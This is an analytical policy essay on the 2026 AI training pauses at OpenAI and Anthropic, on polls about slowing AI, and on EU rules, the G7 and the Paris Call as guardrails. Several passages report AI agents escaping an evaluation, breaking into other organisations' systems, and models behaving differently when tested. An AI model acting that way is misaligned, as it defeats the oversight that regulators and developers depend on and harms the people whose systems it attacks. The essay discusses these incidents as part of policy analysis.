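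Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the rise doesn't show what investors thought of pausing. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, and the prospectus had disclosed the delay a month before. Amodei also wrote in the essay announcing the delay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from others, and shares in companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

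The biggest sacrifice may have been an earlier delay that got less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches. He has an interest in describing his company as willing to make sacrifices, but the claim is plausible because going four months without selling a finished model is a greater sacrifice than starting the next one six weeks late.

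### What rivals did meanwhile

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Anthropic had clearly been preparing the model for much longer, so it wasn't trying to exploit the pause, but it didn't delay the launch either. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 while its own next pre-training run was on hold. A company can therefore delay its future models while still releasing new ones based on work it has already done.

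OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much from pausing first. In the quarter when OpenAI paused twice, Anthropic "struggled" relative to OpenAI and others, in thezvi's view, partly because Astra impressed customers. Sales in a given quarter depend mostly on models trained before it, so any damage from the pauses would appear later. But there is no evidence here that a laboratory that stops for two weeks will immediately fall behind. Two weeks is too short to test the more serious fear that a rival would use a pause of six months or a year to overtake.

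Disclosure influenced rivals more than the pauses did. OpenAI's admission in July led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents. Meta and Google later reported incidents too, Google only after an enquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Anthropic then paused some of the same kinds of work as OpenAI, but to fix its own systems. Neither company offered to keep its work paused if the other did the same.

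For that reason, the 2026 pauses provide little evidence about whether a deliberate pause could bring rivals into negotiations. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes such a pause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the offer is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. The nuclear moratorium is the better precedent for this plan. Stopping tests first helped start talks in 1958, but the talks had produced no treaty by the time testing resumed.

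### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

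The change made the pause depend on rivals as well as on danger, following the same logic as the race between countries. The argument is serious, but the new rule would weaken the duty to stop most when the race is closest, which is also when developers would have the least time for safety work.

After reading the prospectus in October, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless others did too. Anthropic did somewhat better than that. It had already moved its pre-training date without waiting for anyone, and in November it added the 14-day limit on using new models for research.

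The pauses since February have lasted weeks, or a few months in the case of Mythos, and the company has kept selling its products throughout. They therefore don't show that the old pledge was unnecessary. A written commitment matters most when stopping would make a company lose its place among the leaders, and neither company has yet stopped under those conditions. A pledge is also weak protection if the company that made it can rewrite it, which is a reason to put the duty to stop into law.

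More evidence may come in January, when Anthropic will either start pre-training or extend the delay. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have begun working with the company. If they see enough of its work, they could report whether its security and alignment had improved by then or the planned date had simply arrived.

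## What surveys of the public and of AI researchers show

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their 2026 pauses without asking the public. In polls taken that September in the United States and France, more people wanted AI development to slow down or pause than wanted it to continue as it was. The size of the gap depends heavily on the alternative that pollsters offer, and few have asked people to choose between a pause and guardrails. AI researchers were much more divided in a large 2023 survey.

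### The main polls

The September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, is probably the most reliable. Neither organization campaigns for or against a pause, and NORC recruits its panel by random selection, so people can't volunteer for it out of worry about AI. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27% at about the right speed (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a pause.

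In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a CBS News/YouGov poll, very few of the 2,051 respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Politico commissioned the British firm Public First to survey people in six countries about a pause. Respondents could choose to pause development of the most advanced models because AI is already capable enough, or to continue it for the benefits. About 48% chose the pause in both France (Clubic, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*) and the United States (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026).

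The Future of Life Institute (2025) published its own poll with its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. It reported that 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it once developers had shown it was safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban and, as Transformer discloses, gives money to Transformer's publisher.

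| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Politico/Public First, United States | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause the most advanced models or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
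| Politico/Public First, France | 13–15 September 2026, 2,094 adults | The same | 48.3% pause, 33.4% continue |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe |

The 2026 polls all followed a burst of alarming news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could escape human control, and Amodei published his call for pacing four days later. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

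Many Americans supported slowing AI development before the news, though the news may have raised that support. In July 2023, 72% of 1,001 Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov carried out the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, a change small enough to be due to chance.

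### Rivals, benefits and rules

On a second question, about international competition, 42.6% of the same French sample accepted that France might fall behind in return for safer and more responsible AI, while 40.2% refused to fall behind even if keeping up meant taking risks. The cautious side's lead shrank from about 15 percentage points on the first question to about two, which is effectively a tie with 2,094 respondents. Among men, 50.3% refused to fall behind, compared with 31% of women. In Britain and Canada, about 53% accepted that their country might fall behind.

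This is the best evidence that mentioning rivals weakens support for slowing down. The comparison is imperfect because the second question also replaced a pause with "safer AI", which a country could pursue without pausing. Lescure's argument that France must catch up would probably persuade more French voters than a general argument against pausing.

In the United States, mentioning competition seemed to have the opposite effect. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. Hardly anyone opposes safe and responsible development, so people who had been unsure about a slowdown could easily choose that option. The AI Policy Institute got a similar result in June 2024, when 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach"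 to moving as fast as possible to be first, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

Neither question addressed whether the United States should slow down if China doesn't. The CBS poll came closer by asking about slowing down and competing with China separately. Most Americans wanted to slow down and also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the United States gives up only part of its lead. Amodei takes a similar position.

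Mentioning benefits in the question also makes a large difference. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, only 5% of Americans supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. A year later, 31% told Politico's pollsters that development should continue, in response to a question that mentioned significant benefits. Opinion may have changed in between, but support for continuing is unlikely to have grown sixfold during a year of bad news about AI, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording.

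Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claimed in an institute press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who chose the status quo from 100. This counts everyone else as an opponent of a race, including anyone who was undecided. A 2025 Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if that was slower, or develop it rapidly despite errors, and 77% chose the first, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). This poll had a similar problem, because the question left out possible benefits of faster AI, such as better medicine.

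People may also accept the benefits of AI without wanting more of it. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. About half (49.5%) rejected the claim that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, but only 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it.

Public support for regulating AI also depends on how it affects jobs. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on an eleven-country survey from spring 2024. People most often wanted strict regulation of AI at work when it destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and support fell sharply if AI also created new jobs. A majority in every country still wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

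### A pause and guardrails in the same poll

The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans in its survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. People could support both. The two shares add up to about 137%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least about 37% must have supported both.

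Those people's answers may have been consistent. Someone can want a pause now and strict rules afterwards, as proposed in the 2023 letter, or support a pause but settle for regulation. Respondents didn't have to choose between a pause and regulation, so the survey doesn't show which of these views they held.

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that people did not see stopping as an option and overwhelmingly wanted development with guardrails. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) also found a demand for rules rather than bans in a nine-country survey. Both are evidence against public support for a permanent ban, but a six-month pause is a much smaller request. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether companies should stop training stronger models for six months or continue under mandatory independent tests, and by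 describing the likely drawbacks of each.

### How firmly people hold these views

Voters may care more about AI than they once did, which would make these answers harder for governments to ignore. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France, and just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It ranked above immigration, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. But a worry about the next five years may not decide how someone votes this year.

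Many Europeans haven't formed a clear view. Dessewffy reports that between 41% and 45% of people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or answered "don't know" when asked about AI's merits. A campaign for or against a pause could still persuade many of them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of Americans also gave no opinion on slowing AI down, although most had followed the news.

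People also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Support for a pause might fall if people thought it would take away a service they used, so supporters of a pause in training have a good reason to explain that people would keep those services.

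In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs, compared with 33% for human extinction. A pause may disappoint people who mainly fear for their jobs, because companies could keep replacing workers with existing models.

Most of the polls on slowing down AI come from North America and western Europe. People elsewhere may be less worried. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can like AI and still want it to develop more slowly, but these polls don't show that people around the world support a global pause.

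### What a majority can establish

These polls suggest that a government could slow AI development without strong public opposition, at least at first. In the United States, it could find support in both parties, since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax, yet his 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, and 39% of Americans trust neither to handle AI well.

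Krueger's claim that American voters want a pause on AI itself is partly right. A pause was the most popular answer in Politico's poll, but it fell just short of a majority, and many who chose it might accept something weaker.

A majority can also show whether the public consents, which matters to anyone who thinks voters should decide how much risk to accept. The 2025 statement would keep its ban until there was strong public support for lifting it. According to the institute's own figures, that support doesn't exist yet. It could grow if developers showed that superhuman AI was safe, but 30% of Americans said nobody should develop it.

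Polls can't show whether a pause would work. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which measures public fear rather than the danger itself. Respondents have no special knowledge of whether inspectors could find hidden chips or whether safety researchers would make good use of six months. A parliament can learn little from support for a "pause" about how long it should last or what punishment a company should face for breaking it.

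### What AI researchers want

Researchers know more about the technology than the public, but they have chosen to work on it, and a pause could stop their own projects. The largest available survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 people who had published AI research. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked them which rate of progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future".

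About 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, slightly more preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed. According to The Decoder, 15.6% wanted progress to be "much faster", about three times the share who wanted it "much slower". Just over half thought that public concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed the worry that China or a competitor would gain from a slowdown, but most researchers still didn't want one. That result was a serious problem for the 2023 campaign's claim to speak for the field. The survey is weaker evidence about opinion today, because respondents answered before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers or taken on a large share of AI research.

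Newer surveys of researchers are much smaller. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI professionals and reports little agreement on when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Safety researchers mostly wanted AGI deployed "eventually, but not soon", though the survey included only about ten of them.

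In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop them. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points. Nearly half of the respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so some who wanted a slowdown may not have expected a disaster.

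The results can't show a change since 2023 because Cybernews asked different people a different question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of experts may include too many who are optimistic about their field, and that different wording can produce substantially different answers. To measure a change, AI Impacts would need to ask a similar group its 2023 question again.

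## The case for innovation within democratically set guardrails

Supporters of guardrails think elected bodies should decide how much risk to accept from AI and turn that decision into law. They think binding rules can deal with the dangers while development continues. The first parts of the European Union's AI Act have applied since February 2025, so there is now a short record to test this argument against.

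### Why elected bodies should decide

Any rule on AI depends on how people weigh a possible catastrophe against benefits such as better medicine. Experts have no special authority on that question. The head of an AI company would profit from one of the answers, and the signatories of an open letter speak only for themselves. A parliament has a better claim to decide because it answers to the people who will live with the result, including patients waiting for a treatment and workers whose jobs may disappear. Voters can also remove a government that gets it wrong, a power they don't have over company heads such as Sam Altman or advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute.

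Lawmakers can regulate one danger without restricting the rest of the technology. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Other image generators can stay on the market. A pause in training stronger models would not have affected the banned apps, because they already exist.

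Lawmakers can also correct their mistakes. EU lawmakers added this ban to the 2024 AI Act in July 2026. Governments can also relax a rule that proves too strict, as the US National Institutes of Health did with its rules on recombinant DNA when the feared accidents didn't happen. A treaty that two rival powers must agree to change would be much harder to correct. But revision only works if people survive the first mistake and can learn from it, which Yudkowsky doubts.

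### Barrot's four principles and Macron's certificate

Barrot, who had refused a moratorium in 2023, returned to the subject in August 2026 as France's minister for Europe and foreign affairs. KultureGeek reported that he told a meeting of business leaders that AI needed a "discipline" based on four principles:

- evaluate models before deploying them
- monitor them afterwards
- report incidents
- share information between states

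He stressed that he did not want to hold back innovation or slow progress. He called his approach a third way between AI without guardrails and AI under censorship.

Suppose evaluators test a model for use in banks but miss a flaw that lets it move money without permission. A bank in Lyon notices odd transfers while monitoring the model. The developer reports the incident to the French authorities, who warn other countries, and banks there switch the function off the same day. No single check has to be perfect, because later checks can catch what earlier ones miss. Medicines regulators work in a similar way, with trials before a drug goes on sale and reports of side effects afterwards.

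In 2023 Barrot said little about losing control of AI. This time he spoke of a creature escaping its creator, and cited the July attack on Hugging Face as an example. The example fits his argument poorly because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. His first principle would not have prevented the attack unless it also covered how to run evaluations safely.

In November, Macron said in a video address quoted by the Ukrainian news site Focus that AI should undergo an audit and prior certification, "roughly as we do for toys". Certification is stricter than Barrot's first principle because a product that needs a certificate can't be sold without one. Barrot did not say what test result should keep a model off the market.

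The comparison with toys is less reassuring than it sounds. Toy makers in the EU can usually certify their own products if they follow agreed standards, and inspectors know what to look for, such as small parts that a child could swallow. Frontier models have no equally settled standards and, unlike toys, can behave differently when they are being tested. Von der Leyen's comparison with aircraft would support Macron's argument better.

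### What the EU can already enforce

The AI Act makes some of these ideas compulsory. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

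For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales, so a company that feared losing a lead of several months might choose to pay it. The power to restrict access is therefore probably the stronger threat.

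Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Under the code, a developer should continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the severe risks acceptable, and should otherwise reduce them first. This is already a conditional pause on paper, but the developer sets the criteria and judges whether the model meets them.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. An Italian news report called this an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to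 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. That is not slow for a complicated legal case, but both companies had released new models in the meantime.

### One dangerous model under three rules

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model more powerful than any on the market. Training starts in January and finishes in March, when a test shows that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. In April the company's staff start using the model to help build a successor, and in June the company launches the model in Europe.

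The table shows what would happen under three rules: a worldwide six-month pause in training from 1 January with no new rules afterwards, the EU's present rules, and a conditional pause that this test result would trigger.

| Company's plan | Six-month pause | EU rules | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: start training | Wait until July | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| March: test finds the dangerous ability | Same result in September | Reduce the risk before launch | Stop further training |
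| April: staff use the model to build a successor | Wait until October | Go ahead | Stop |
| June: launch in Europe | Wait until December | The Commission can restrict access | Wait for a new test to show that the danger is gone |

The six-month pause stops the company earliest, but nobody learns about the dangerous ability until September. Unless researchers and regulators have used the time well, the company's staff get the same model six months later. The pause also delays harmless models. If one new model in ten had such an ability, the pause would delay the other nine too.

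The EU rules apply mainly at launch. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply them during testing. They would apply if a model escaped from the test and affected the European market. If this model attacked a German power company in March, the Commission could act only after the attack. The developer could also launch the model in the United States and leave Europe out. Macron's certificate would also apply at launch, but the developer would have to wait for approval, whereas now the Commission has to step in.

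The conditional pause works best in this example because it stops the company as soon as anyone knows about the danger and wouldn't delay a harmless model. But this depends on the test detecting the ability. If the model had behaved differently during the test and the ability had stayed hidden, neither the conditional pause nor the EU rules would have stopped the launch. The six-month pause would have delayed it, but only until December.

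### "Stop the clock"

The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act's main duties for two years.

France joined the campaign that November. At a summit in Berlin, Le Hénanff supported Germany's call for a delay and asked for a 12-month freeze on the high-risk duties to give companies time to adapt, according to CADE Project's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Sweden and Czechia also wanted a delay. Spain and the Netherlands objected that this would weaken the safeguards before they could work.

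The campaign largely succeeded. The law delaying the duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have started. According to Legal 500, duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing will start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts in August 2028. Makers of medical devices will face the Act's duties more than five years after Barrot described such rules to deputies.

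The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up national authorities. These are fair reasons, because a company can't follow a standard that nobody has written. But the delay will have lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on sale when the duties start is exempt unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore escape duties that would apply to a competitor's identical program launched a month later.

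Lawmakers postponed other AI rules but not the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the dispute over a pause. The delay still weakens the case that guardrails are a dependable alternative. France rejected a six-month pause in AI training and later asked for AI rules to be delayed by twelve months. Both choices make sense for a government that wants its companies to catch up, but the request for a delay weakened the protection France had offered as an alternative to a pause.

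The same law introduced the ban on non-consensual sexual images, which began to apply about four months later. The EU can evidently move quickly when a rule is simple and popular. Testing frontier models for loss of control is more like the duties the EU postponed, because it also depends on standards that experts are still developing.

### The G7 group that Washington declined to join

France chaired the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in 2026. In May, the G7's digital ministers agreed that AI could pose "certain risks" and promised an innovation-friendly approach to them, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). Le Hénanff considered it progress that the United States had agreed to discuss AI safety at all.

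She then tried to set up a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. After ministerial meetings in September and October, she told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and warned of unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

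The official may have been right that the proposal was vague, since France's summary of the October meeting mentioned a group only as something to consider. But negotiators could have made the proposal more precise if Washington had wanted it. The other six countries could have gone ahead without the United States, but most of the models they would want to test are American. France planned to reopen the talks in December and to continue the work in Europe with its national AI safety institute.

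More countries supported testing in principle. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including Germany's chancellor and von der Leyen, called for mandatory tests before companies deploy advanced models. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders did not ask anyone to slow or block research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

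### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November Macron gathered about fifty heads of government, company leaders, researchers and others, in Paris and online, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The six countries among the first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026).

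The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and create ways to interrupt their operation. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. Together they committed to a common framework for testing models for misuse and loss of control. They will also publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

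The repository could help people compare models from different companies in a standard format. The promise to create ways to interrupt a model comes closest to a pause. But a company can already switch off a model on its own servers, and the commitments reported so far don't specify what would require it to do so or who could give the order.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's communiqué. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said he had nothing against the agreement's contents but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Anthropic released two new models on the day it signed the Call, which did not require it to wait.

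In NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone". Yet Britain and the US Treasury secretary took part without Britain being among the first signatories or the US government signing. China, Google and Meta were missing too, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The UAE newspaper Al Bayan noticed that nobody on the list of participants officially represented the EU. The European Commission holds the only binding powers France could use against a foreign developer, so France would need its help to make the Call enforceable.

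### Slow laws, missed dangers and foreign rivals

Critics of guardrails point out that laws lag behind the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. One of the Act's advisory bodies adopted its rules of procedure only in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. But a moratorium would also need a law, which parliaments would probably take a long time to pass. They could save some time by setting general duties in law and letting a technical agency update the tests.

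Governments can act within days if they already have the power. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and both went offline worldwide four days after their launch. The shutdown also cut off about 150 organisations that had access to one of the models, Mythos 5, to look for weaknesses in infrastructure such as water and energy networks, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine*. A power to stop AI quickly should come with published criteria and a way to appeal, or it may stop useful work for poor reasons.

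Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments could do more with the laws they have. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. But hacking laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove if nobody at the company had told its AI agents whom to attack.

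Tests also miss dangers, as Anthropic found when its pre-release checks gave it no warning of severe misalignment. Barrot's later steps, monitoring and incident reports, are a good answer if people can repair the damage, but not if they lose control in a way that nobody could reverse. Supporters of a pause are right that this danger calls for something stronger, but a pause also depends on tests in the end, because somebody still has to decide whether the next model is safe when the pause is over.

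The EU rules are weakest against harm that occurs before a model is released. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the summer's incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act has exemptions for research. The companies might challenge that interpretation in court. Extending the law to training and internal use, as Amodei has proposed, would be clearer. Inspectors could then intervene before a company used a dangerous model to build the next one.

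Finally, the EU can't stop anyone from training a model in Texas or Shenzhen. Any national measure has this problem, but it is worse for a country that pauses alone, because its companies stop while their rivals continue. Guardrails are less of a burden, so a country can more easily keep them when others refuse to adopt them. The EU can also make foreign companies follow its rules in return for access to its market of about 450 million people. But it has little influence over a secret military project or a company with no European customers, and a model developed by either could still attack a European hospital.

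### Guardrails with a power to halt training

Supporters of guardrails and supporters of a pause could both vote for a law that lets a regulator halt training when a model is dangerous, but they would disagree about what to do when the evidence of danger is unclear.

Imagine that testers give a model 20 chances to break into a simulated power station, and it fails every time. If the regulator may stop only models that it can show to be dangerous, training continues. If the developer has to show that the model would succeed less than 1% of the time, 20 trials are far too few. A model with a success rate of p fails n independent trials in a row with probability

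(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 20, this probability is 82%, so a model at the limit would usually pass. To reduce it below 5%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Even then, the result would mean little if the model behaved differently in real use.

A strict enough standard could turn a guardrail into a pause of unknown length, while a lenient one might never stop anyone. Once both sides accept that someone should have the power to halt training, much of their disagreement is about what the standard should be and who has to meet it. They could compromise on those questions more easily than on whether AI development should stop.

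Barrot and Yudkowsky could not accept the compromise. Barrot promised not to slow progress, but a regulator would slow it every time it used this power. Yudkowsky would not wait for a test result, because he thinks laboratories could cross the critical line without noticing. Many people hold views between these two. Amodei already wants a law that blocks models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities, and Macron's certificate would only need to be extended from release to training.

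### Who speaks for the public?

Supporters of a pause and supporters of guardrails both say the public should decide, and each group believes the public agrees with it. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to unelected technology leaders making decisions that affect everyone. Supporters of guardrails object to leaving the decision to companies or campaigners, because neither is elected.

Supporters of guardrails can point to votes. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. In November 2026, the leaders of all 27 EU countries met in Dublin and called for faster use of AI while continuing to contain its risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Supporters of a pause have polls and petitions but no comparable vote. Unlike people answering a poll, a parliament has to consider AI policy alongside problems such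 as funding hospitals and dealing with foreign competitors.

The best reply is that if companies are risking everybody's life, people should be able to refuse consent beforehand. In the polls, more people wanted to slow down than to continue. An irreversible disaster would also take the choice away from later voters, while a pause would preserve it. But delay has irreversible effects too, because patients who die during a pause lose their say in whether to end it.

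National votes also leave out most of the people affected. A model trained in California could harm or help people in Kenya, who have no vote in American or French elections. An international agreement would represent more countries, but it wouldn't necessarily be more democratic. One of the six countries that signed the Paris Call was Bahrain, where the king appoints the government.

The democratic argument is about who should decide, so it is compatible with a pause. If a parliament heard the evidence and voted for a moratorium, that vote would have as much authority as the one for the AI Act. Barrot and Lescure rejected a pause in comments to the press, which have less authority than a parliamentary vote.
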